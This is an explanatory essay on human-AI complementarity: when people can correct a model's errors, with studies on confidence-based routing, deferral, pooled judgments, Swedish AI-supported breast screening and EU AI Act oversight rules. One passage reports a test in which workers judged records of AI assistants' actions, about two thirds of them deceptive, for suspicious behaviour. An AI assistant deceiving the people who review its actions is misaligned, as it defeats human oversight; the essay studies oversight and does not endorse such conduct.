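A person can correct a machine only in cases that the machine gets wrong and the person gets right, which are called the complementarity region. Two studies measured this region for language models in 2026. In the first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to 420 paid online workers. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and spotting deception. On the 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the workers' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time.

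The complementarity region was 8.9% of the questions, so someone who always picked the right answer when either the human or the model had it would have scored about 78%. The best rule that Xu and colleagues found for combining the answers scored 69.3%. That is about four more right answers than GPT-5-mini gave alone, and the study was much too small to rule out chance as the cause.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a larger region where the machine was wrong and the humans were right, covering 12.7% of 3,957 questions. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of the questions, and groups of three workers were right on 62.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either side had it would therefore have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The team tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and human-machine pairing. Even when the team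 picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sides alone.

These regions probably overstate what people could add, because they include lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, someone tossing a coin is right on half of the machine's errors. If the machine is right 65.3% of the time, coin tosses alone would produce a region of 17%. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, workers read records of an AI assistant's actions and decided whether its behaviour was suspicious. They disagreed with GPT-5-mini on about 60% of the records, which the team describes as a great opportunity. But the workers were right on only 42% and the model on 58%. About two thirds of the assistants were deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would have been right more often than either.

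Both teams also chose questions that the machines often got wrong. Xu and colleagues left one set of factual questions out of the comparison because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of them correctly. A human could have corrected it on at most 1.7% of them.

### Why the machine's confidence missed the right cases

A machine's low confidence can help locate its errors, but handing those questions to people helps only if they answer them more accurately. Xu and colleagues tested routing rules that used the machine's answer when its confidence was high and the workers' answer when it was low. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 35.2% for the workers' majority vote. These questions were hard for people too, so the best rules left at least 93% of all questions to the machine.

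A machine's confidence can also fail to pick out its errors at all. A common measure of metacognitive sensitivity is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. GPT-5-mini's AUC was 0.81 on a sample of questions from all the tests but about 0.50 on the deception tests, where people's mistakes differed most from the machine's. Shi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini.

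Rescaling a machine's confidence to match its accuracy may not show a human which answers to check. A machine that is right on 80% of scans and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but a radiologist can't tell from its confidence which scans to check. Developers can usually correct poor calibration after training a model. To make its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, they generally have to change the model or how they measure its confidence.

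Routing worked better in a study of fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a program and online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The program searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgments that matched the most common one. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual workers were right on 75.1% and their majority vote on 80.6%.

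But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the program was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it gave one of the best results, which may slightly overstate the gain, but the same cut-off worked again in a later round. Both the program and the workers did worse on these sentences than on the rest, but the workers' accuracy fell much less.

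### How good does the confidence have to be?

Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots shows how much people can gain when a machine's confidence is informative. On each trial, people answered first, saw the machine's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the right one. The table gives the results for the five machines. Its last column gives the accuracy that Li and Steyvers's formula predicts for someone who uses the machine's confidence perfectly but is equally sure of all their own answers.

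| Machine's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People came close to ideal use with every machine, much closer than in most of the experiments described so far. Machine confidence that nearly always separated right answers from wrong ones raised final accuracy by 11 points without changing how often the machine was right. But these machines were wrong at least a third of the time, so people had plenty of errors to correct and practice at correcting them.

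The more accurate a machine is, the better its confidence estimates must be to help a human correct it. The next table applies the same formula to a radiologist who reads 76% of scans correctly, whatever the kind of scan. The number in brackets is the share of the machine's errors that the pair removes.

| AUC of the machine's confidence | Pair with an 80% machine | Pair with a 95% machine |
|---|---|---|
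| 0.76 | 84.7% (24%) | 95.1% (2%) |
| 0.89 | 88.6% (43%) | 96.0% (20%) |
| 0.99 | 93.5% (67%) | 98.0% (59%) |

When the machines have an AUC of 0.76, the radiologist removes about a quarter of the weaker machine's errors but almost none of the stronger (95%) machine's. Most of the stronger machine's less confident answers are still more likely to be right than the radiologist's. The radiologist should therefore take over only when its confidence is very low, which is rare at an AUC of 0.76. Shi and colleagues measured AUCs below 0.76.

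The person's confidence matters too. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers reused the distorted photographs that Steyvers and colleagues had shown to people and image-recognition networks. For each photograph, a statistical rule took the answer of whichever side was more likely to be right, given its confidence and past record. Joint accuracy rose by about as much when the people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well as when the networks' confidence did.

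### Who should hand over the cases?

A person could also pass the cases they find difficult to the machine. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared this with having the machine pass cases to the person. People sorted 100 photographs, choosing from ten categories for each, and the AI was right on 77 of them.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
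| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who can pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which passes photographs to people | 87.0% |

In the last arrangement, the AI handed a person every photograph for which its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the people's average accuracy. Perfect selection would have reached about 90%, so this rule captured most of the available gain. It helped even when the person was less accurate than the AI, and only three of the 146 people made the pair less accurate than the AI alone. The researchers calculated these results afterwards from the answers of people who had sorted all the photographs, without knowing which ones the AI would have handed over. A person who sees only difficult cases all day might do worse.

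People were bad at choosing which photographs to give the AI. They gave it fewer of the easy ones, but among the hard ones, their choices did not depend on difficulty. In a second experiment, the researchers told one group to keep only the photographs they were certain about. That group gained 1.9 points, which may have been due to chance. When the software enforced the rule, the gain was 2.7 points, but people still did no better than the AI alone.

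Fügener and colleagues conclude that the people were willing to delegate but didn't know their own abilities well enough. Still, among the photographs they kept, they were right more often when certain (87%) than when least certain (43%). But a person's doubt doesn't show that the machine will do better, since a blurred photograph may be hard for both to identify.

### Asking for the human's judgment first

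Routing removes the person from most cases. A hospital that wants a radiologist to decide every case can ask for a diagnosis before showing the machine's verdict, so that the radiologist has to study the scan and can't simply adopt the machine's answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced overuse of the machine, and Shi and colleagues suggest testing the method on errors the machine makes with high confidence.

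Recording a diagnosis before seeing the machine's doesn't completely prevent people from following wrong advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who had started with the right diagnosis sometimes still switched to the AI's wrong one. A bigger problem is that people who decide every case usually lose more by rejecting a strong machine's correct advice than by accepting its wrong advice. Recording a diagnosis first could make them reject more correct advice if they become attached to their first answers.

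Two of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed can be roughly compared. In the knee study, radiologists saw the machine's verdict right after recording their own. When it contradicted them, they kept 91% of their right answers and 84% of their wrong ones. In the colorectal study, as Berger and colleagues describe it, doctors diagnosed 504 video clips without advice, then again with advice at least two weeks later. When the machine contradicted them, they kept 64% of their right answers and about a quarter of their wrong ones.

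This fits the idea that committing to an answer makes people harder to move in either direction. But the two studies also differed in their tasks and machines, and some of the colorectal doctors would have changed their answers after two weeks without any advice. To settle the question, an experiment would have to vary only the order.

A first diagnosis is also useful for measurement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* recommends recording one in experiments so that researchers can calculate how well an ideal decision maker would have combined the human's and the machine's judgments. A hospital could also record first diagnoses, because without knowing what its radiologists thought before they saw the machine's diagnosis, it can't measure its complementarity region or find out whether their overrides help.

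### Showing evidence without a verdict

A machine can also show what it found and leave the conclusion to the person. Jain and colleagues tested this on the low-confidence sentences in their fact-checking study. They compared unassisted workers with nine groups of about 70 people who saw different parts of the program's output, including search results, quotations from web pages, the program's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence.

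Only search results with quotations raised accuracy significantly. Workers who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the program's verdict was right (71.3% for unassisted workers) and 64.0% of the time when it was wrong (61.5% for unassisted workers). Workers who also saw the program's reasoning and verdict did better when the program was right, reaching 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong. Two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, made no difference in either case, perhaps because people ignored them.

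Quotations can help a worker correct the program even when the program draws the wrong conclusion from them. The worker can notice that a sentence from a reliable web page contradicts the program's verdict, which isn't possible when the program shows only the verdict.

Hiding which answer the machine prefers is not enough to help people correct it. Shi and colleagues showed workers three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. On questions that Sonnet got wrong alone, workers were right 20.6% of the time with these suggestions and 36.7% without help. The complementarity region therefore shrank from 12.7% of questions to about 7%, although the workers' overall accuracy hardly changed. On two of the tests, when the right answer was among the lower-ranked suggestions, workers who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. Part of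 the drop in accuracy may instead be because, on some tests, Sonnet could search the web when it worked alone but not when it wrote the suggestions.

With evidence and routing together, Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for routing to unassisted workers. But the workers given evidence came from a pool that had worked on earlier rounds, so some of the two-point gain may come from practice.

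Practice made a difference later. When the team repeated the experiment, unassisted workers were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped workers on the low-confidence sentences. The full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now reduced the odds of a right answer by about 27%. A likely reason is that practised workers could find the same web pages themselves, so the program's evidence gave them little new information.

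Routing still worked, and it reached 90.3% with unassisted workers. This study shows that a hospital can't test a form of help once and assume it will keep working. It can't show what happens when machines get better, because only the people improved, not the machine.

### Pooling independent judgments

In all these forms of help, a person still has to decide how much to trust the machine. Statistical pooling removes that decision by having people and machines judge each case separately and combining their answers with a fixed rule.

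*Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a large test led by Nikolas Zöller. The team simulated different kinds of groups using more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, made by medical professionals and five AI models. On average, groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians. Adding a human to an AI group still improved its accuracy, and groups of several humans and several AI models did best. When the AI models failed, humans often knew the right diagnosis.

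Pooling can succeed where a person with the last word fails, because a person may defend their first answer or discount a verdict for coming from a machine. Pooling can also weight each judge by past record. It keeps the human judgments independent, since nobody sees the machine's answer before giving their own. Shi and colleagues' workers lost some of that independence when they saw Sonnet's suggestions.

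Agreement is also stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because wrong answers then tend to differ from one another. Suppose two AI models each give the right diagnosis 70% of the time, a doctor does so 60% of the time, and all three err independently. The group chooses any diagnosis that at least two of them give, and otherwise follows the first AI. If there are so many possible diagnoses that two of them almost never make the same mistake, the group is right 82.6% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, it would be right only 74.2% of the time, because any two that are wrong give the same answer. Without the doctor, the two AI models would be right 70% of the time on either kind of question.

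Majority votes improve accuracy less than they would if judges' errors were independent, because judges share errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosing cancer without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average, and their majority votes were right 70.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the votes would have been right 75.6% of the time. Groups that mix people and models may lose less to shared errors. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors were with each other (0.60), and Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern.

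The Max Planck study is also limited because its groups existed only in a simulation, and because the doctors and the models read the same written summaries, as in Goh and colleagues' trial.

The main drawback of pooling is the labour, since in its simplest form people have to judge every case from scratch. In the fact-checking study, unassisted workers made about 25 judgments an hour, and the analysis used an average of 5.5 judgments per sentence. At that rate, judging all 1,918 sentences takes about 420 hours. Giving people only the 280 low-confidence sentences takes about 61 hours and produces about 31 more right answers than the program alone, or one for every two hours of work. Showing people evidence slowed them to about 15 judgments an hour, but each extra right answer took less work, about an hour and a half.

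A hospital with two AI models could reduce the doctor's work by consulting the doctor only when the models disagree. In the example with many possible diagnoses, this loses no accuracy, because the doctor can't outvote two models that agree. The hospital would consult the doctor on 51 cases in 100, and the doctor's answers would add about 13 right diagnoses. If both models were right 90% of the time, it would consult the doctor on only 19 cases, and the doctor would add about five. The doctor adds fewer right diagnoses in total as the models improve, but about as many per consultation.

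That assumes the doctor is still right 60% of the time on the cases where the models disagree, which are probably harder than average. It also assumes that the models never make the same mistake. When they do, they agree, so nobody asks the doctor.

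## Should a superior machine decide alone, advise a human, or hand over some cases?

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 knee scans to read. Its machine is right on 95% of them, its radiologists are right on 80%, and the machine's errors are independent of the radiologists'. The hospital can let the machine decide every case, let a radiologist decide every case with the machine's advice, or let the machine decide most cases and hand the rest to a radiologist.

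The machine makes 500 errors when it works alone. When it advises the radiologist, the two disagree on 2,300 scans, and the machine is right on 1,900 of those. A radiologist who overrides it in 30% of the disagreements, without being able to tell which verdicts are wrong, corrects 120 errors and adds 570, bringing the pair's total to 950.

Now suppose the machine hands over the 1,000 scans it is least certain about, of which it would get only 70% right. (This is realistic, because if the evidence from torn and healthy knees forms two overlapping bell curves, a machine that is right on 95% of all scans is right on about 68% of the tenth where its evidence is weakest.) The radiologist, still right on 80%, makes 200 errors on these scans, while the machine would have made 300.

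| Arrangement | Errors | Scans a radiologist reads |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides alone | 500 | 0 |
| Machine advises a radiologist | 950 | 10,000 |
| Machine hands over 1,000 scans | 400 | 1,000 |

This order depends on the radiologist. If the scans that the machine classifies with low confidence are also hard for people, and the radiologist gets only 70% of them right, handing them over does not reduce total errors. At 60%, total errors rise to 600. Advice could also produce the fewest errors. A radiologist who rejected 60% of the wrong verdicts they disagreed with, and only 5% of the correct ones, would bring the total down to 355. But that radiologist would be rejecting wrong advice at 12 times the rate of correct advice, while the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets rejected it at only 1.2 times the rate.

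Handing over difficult cases along with the machine's advice can lead to more errors. If the radiologist sees the machine's verdicts on the 1,000 difficult scans and defers to them in 70% of disagreements, as before, they make 270 errors on those scans instead of 200.

### When one kind of error costs more

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 knees are torn, and the accuracies above apply equally to torn and healthy knees. The next table adds a fourth arrangement, in which the hospital treats a knee as torn if either the machine or the radiologist classifies it as torn. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors when a missed tear counts 1, 10 or 50 times as much as a false alarm.

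| Arrangement | Missed tears | False alarms | Cost at 1 | Cost at 10 | Cost at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 100 | 400 | 500 | 1,400 | 5,400 |
| Advice, 30% overridden | 190 | 760 | 950 | 2,660 | 10,260 |
| 1,000 scans handed over | 80 | 320 | 400 | 1,120 | 4,320 |
| Torn if either thinks so | 20 | 1,920 | 1,940 | 2,120 | 2,920 |

The order of the first three arrangements doesn't depend on how bad each error is, because in any pair of them, the one with fewer missed tears also has fewer false alarms. The fourth misses fewer tears than the machine alone or handing over some cases, but raises more false alarms. It is better than the machine alone if a missed tear is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than handing over some cases if a missed tear is more than about 27 times as bad.

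The opposite rule, which treats a knee as torn only if both agree, suits cases where a false alarm leads to needless surgery. It misses 480 tears but raises only 80 false alarms, so it works better than handing over cases once a false alarm is about 1.7 times as harmful as a missed tear.

Neither result is a good argument for adding a radiologist, because the hospital could adjust the machine instead. If the machine's evidence follows the bell curves, lowering its cut-off until it misses only 20 tears produces about 1,340 false alarms, well below the pair's 1,920. A fair comparison would therefore pit the pair against a machine whose cut-off already weighs the harm of missed tears against that of false alarms.

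The radiologist's time matters as well. Handing over 1,000 scans prevents 100 errors, so at $10 a scan each prevented error costs $100. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose a measure that includes such costs:

net gain = gain over the better member − λ × cost of the interaction.

Here λ is the smallest improvement an institution will accept for each unit of cost. The hospital in the example avoids 0.1 errors per scan read, so handing over cases is worthwhile if its λ is below 0.1.

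### Choosing an arrangement for fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested these choices by having 1,501 people each judge 30 statements as true or false. The statements came from a database based on Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which it had made without internet access.

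The AI's probabilities were calibrated. For each one, the researchers estimated how often people who saw it judged correctly, and compared that with how often they would have been right by following the AI. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than if they had followed it. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow the AI.

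The best arrangement was therefore to let the AI decide outside that range and hand the statements within it to a human. A second experiment with 2,000 new people tested this plan against four alternatives. The table also includes the AI alone.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
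| AI decides alone | 73.3% |
| AI hands over uncertain statements without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI hands over uncertain statements with its probability | 74.9% |

Both versions of handing over cases did better than the AI alone and the advised people. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements handed to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense, since a probability near 50% tells people little. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a similar conclusion from the 2023 radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. Unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using AI, the best system gives each case to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

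More elaborate cooperation would have added little. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best statistical rule for combining people's answers with the AI's probabilities would have reached 75.3%.

They also checked whether vaguer advice would keep people attentive, which is the reason for giving staff a less reliable machine. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. But showing the exact probability still helped more than the reduced effort hurt.

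People under-used the AI mostly because they were overconfident in their own research. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the 2023 study, by contrast, judged their own evidence fairly well but gave the AI's too little weight. A hospital and a fact-checking service might therefore need different training to correct under-use of the AI.

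In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with a much better AI. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model, assess 5,000 of the statements with web access, and used the first experiment to predict how people would respond.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
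| AI hands over uncertain statements | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements handed over | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Advised people score slightly higher than the AI alone when the AI is weaker, but 3.4 points lower when it is better. This fits the claims that a better machine shrinks the human's contribution and can push the pair below the machine. Advised people still get many more statements right with the better AI, which contradicts the claim that the pair gets worse. The gain from handing over some cases falls from 2.3 points with the weaker AI to 0.4 with the better one.

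Even the predicted 0.4 may be too high. It assumes that people do as well on statements that leave Sol unsure after a web search as on those that left GPT-4o unsure without one, but a person with a search engine will probably find the first group harder. Sol also probably leaves people fewer real errors to correct than its score suggests, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

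### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial shows how a health service can use a machine to decide where human attention goes. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

In the study by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also see marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the AI had made an obvious mistake.

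The AI therefore advised on every case but never decided one. What it controlled was how many radiologists looked.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the detection and workload figures. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up, which revealed interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one).

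| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

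Radiologists using AI support found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and about the same number of false alarms. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial tested whether AI support was appreciably worse on this measure and found that it was not.

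AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the others might have surfaced after the two years, and some might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how much the extra detection helped patients.

The trial also had no machine-alone arm. It compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it tested augmentation, not complementarity. The control group's results can't show how the AI would have performed alone, because it never analysed those mammograms. Gommers was right to tell ecancer that the results do not support replacing professionals with AI, but no result from this trial could have supported replacement.

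Other studies have tested AI alone, with mixed results. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that Karin Dembrower and colleagues, also in Sweden, found that AI alone performed as well as two radiologists. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies and estimated that AI alone catches 73.3% of cancers and clears 92.4% of healthy women. That would mean about 760 false alarms per 10,000 healthy women, compared with 150 at the 98.5% rate in the Swedish trial. The comparison is rough because the studies used different cut-offs and populations, but it gives reason to doubt that AI is already the better reader in breast screening. Ciurescu and colleagues also found that accuracy varied so much between settings that each programme should test an AI on its own patients first.

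### Why keep a human who lowers accuracy?

Some people would keep a human decider even where the machine clearly does better on average. Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey object to removing the human, although their paper is about people performing poorly with highly reliable systems. There are several arguments for this view, and each depends on what the human can notice.

One reason to keep a human involved is that conditions change. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the machine's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%. The machine alone now makes 2,500 errors in 10,000 scans, and a radiologist who overrides 30% of disagreements brings this down to 2,350. Overriding at that rate prevents 150 errors while the machine is faulty but adds 450 while it works properly, so it reduces total errors only if the machine is faulty more than three quarters of the time. A radiologist who noticed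 the fault and ignored the machine would cut the errors to 2,000, and could warn everyone else. Handing over uncertain cases may give less protection, because a faulty machine's confidence scores can stay high and nobody looks at the scans it keeps.

Another argument for letting the radiologist override the machine is that they might catch its rare, severe errors. Suppose five of the machine's 500 errors are disasters, such as overlooking a tumour next to the joint. Catching four of them would justify 450 extra ordinary errors if a disaster was more than about 110 times as bad as an ordinary error. But a radiologist who overrides without knowing which verdicts are wrong would catch only about one of the five. If one in 100 of their own wrong overrides was also a disaster, they would add nearly six new disasters.

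Accountability and contestability have value even if they prevent no errors. A patient can ask a radiologist for reasons, dispute the diagnosis and hold someone responsible for it. This supports having a person who answers for decisions and can change them, but it doesn't follow that the person must make every decision. The hospital could accept responsibility for the machine's verdicts and have a radiologist review any that a patient disputes.

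In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green makes the strongest reply to the usual case for human oversight. Green surveyed 41 policies that require it and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected. A human who can't spot a machine's errors provides no protection against them, and the human's presence can make a faulty system seem safe and shift blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who used it. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and that people can oversee it as planned.

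*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside test gave the model an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, and nobody had detected its poor calibration in routine use, even though clinicians were present throughout. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can notice a prediction that contradicts that patient's symptoms, but needs statistics to find out that a model's probabilities are wrong across thousands of patients.

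Green's reply shows that an institution needs evidence for its human safeguard just as it does for its machine, not that machines should decide alone. Complementarity is one form of such evidence, but Ferrario and colleagues argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable joint system. A person who always follows a perfect machine gets reliable results, even though nobody can outperform that machine. A bad doctor and a bad machine can be complementary and still make bad decisions together.

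Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity as one sign of reliability among several. Others include whether the machine predicts the right thing, whether it works equally well for different groups of patients, whether staff are trained to use it, and whether someone monitors it and controls upgrades. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool are both already accurate. Working through every case together would improve results slightly but delay investigations and court hearings, so the laboratory doesn't make complementarity a target. They advise regulators not to mandate it either.

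This seems right for the arrangement as a whole, but it shouldn't replace measuring what the human adds. If training and monitoring are the reasons to trust a human decider, they should help the human catch at least some errors.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. To the extent that is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

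- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article also doesn't require the overseer to make decisions more accurate. It mentions the danger of relying on a machine too much, but not the danger of rejecting its correct verdicts, which did more harm in most of the experiments with strong machines.

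These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

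### What to measure

Before choosing an arrangement, a hospital should test all three on the same cases. It needs scans with known outcomes, the machine's diagnosis and confidence for each, and a radiologist's diagnosis both with and without the machine's advice. Those two diagnoses should come from different radiologists, or from the same one after a long gap, so that the first doesn't influence the second. The hospital can then calculate how many errors each arrangement produces and which patients they affect. It can also try different rules for handing over scans, as long as it checks the chosen rule on new cases.

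A test comparing the machine alone with handing over some cases requires a radiologist to read only the scans that are handed over, because the two arrangements give the same results on the rest. In the example, a test on about 3,000 scans would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 500 and 400 errors per 10,000, and a radiologist would need to read only about 300 of those scans.

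If the machine advises, the most useful single figure is the precision of overrides, the share that turn out to be right. On yes-or-no questions where both kinds of error are equally bad, precision must exceed 50% for overriding to help. The radiologist in the example overrides the machine 690 times and is right 120 times, a precision of 17%. A hospital would need to check only a few dozen of these overrides to see that the precision was too low.

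The threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a missed tear is ten times as bad as a false alarm, overriding a "healthy" verdict helps when the radiologist is right more than 1 time in 11, but overriding a "torn" verdict helps only when the radiologist is right more than 10 times in 11. Hospitals should therefore count the two kinds of override separately. Precision also leaves out the errors that the radiologist let through, so hospitals should report it with the share of the machine's errors that the radiologist corrected.

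After deployment, some of this information disappears unless the hospital deliberately collects it. The software can keep recording the machine's original verdicts, but nobody learns what radiologists would have decided alone unless they read some scans without advice. Without follow-up, nobody learns what happened to the patients whom everyone cleared, either. That is how de Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor could go on misjudging a machine forever. The Swedish trial avoided this gap in follow-up by counting cancers for two years after screening.

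Having radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the machine's verdicts can reveal a change in conditions before the outcomes are known. In 400 scans, the radiologists and the 95% machine should disagree on about 92. If a new scanner cuts the machine's accuracy to 75%, they will disagree on about 140, far more than chance would explain. The sample should include scans on which the machine is confident, since no radiologist would otherwise see them. Sampling gives the hospital much of the protection against changed conditions that people hope to get from having a human decide, without letting the human overturn thousands of correct verdicts.

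Ferrario and colleagues also recommend recording the cost of the human's work, results for each group of patients, and every change of software version. A new comparison is needed after an upgrade, because a rule for handing over cases that used to help can become harmful. If the new machine is right on 85% of its 1,000 least certain scans and the radiologists are still right on 80%, handing those scans to the radiologists adds 50 errors.
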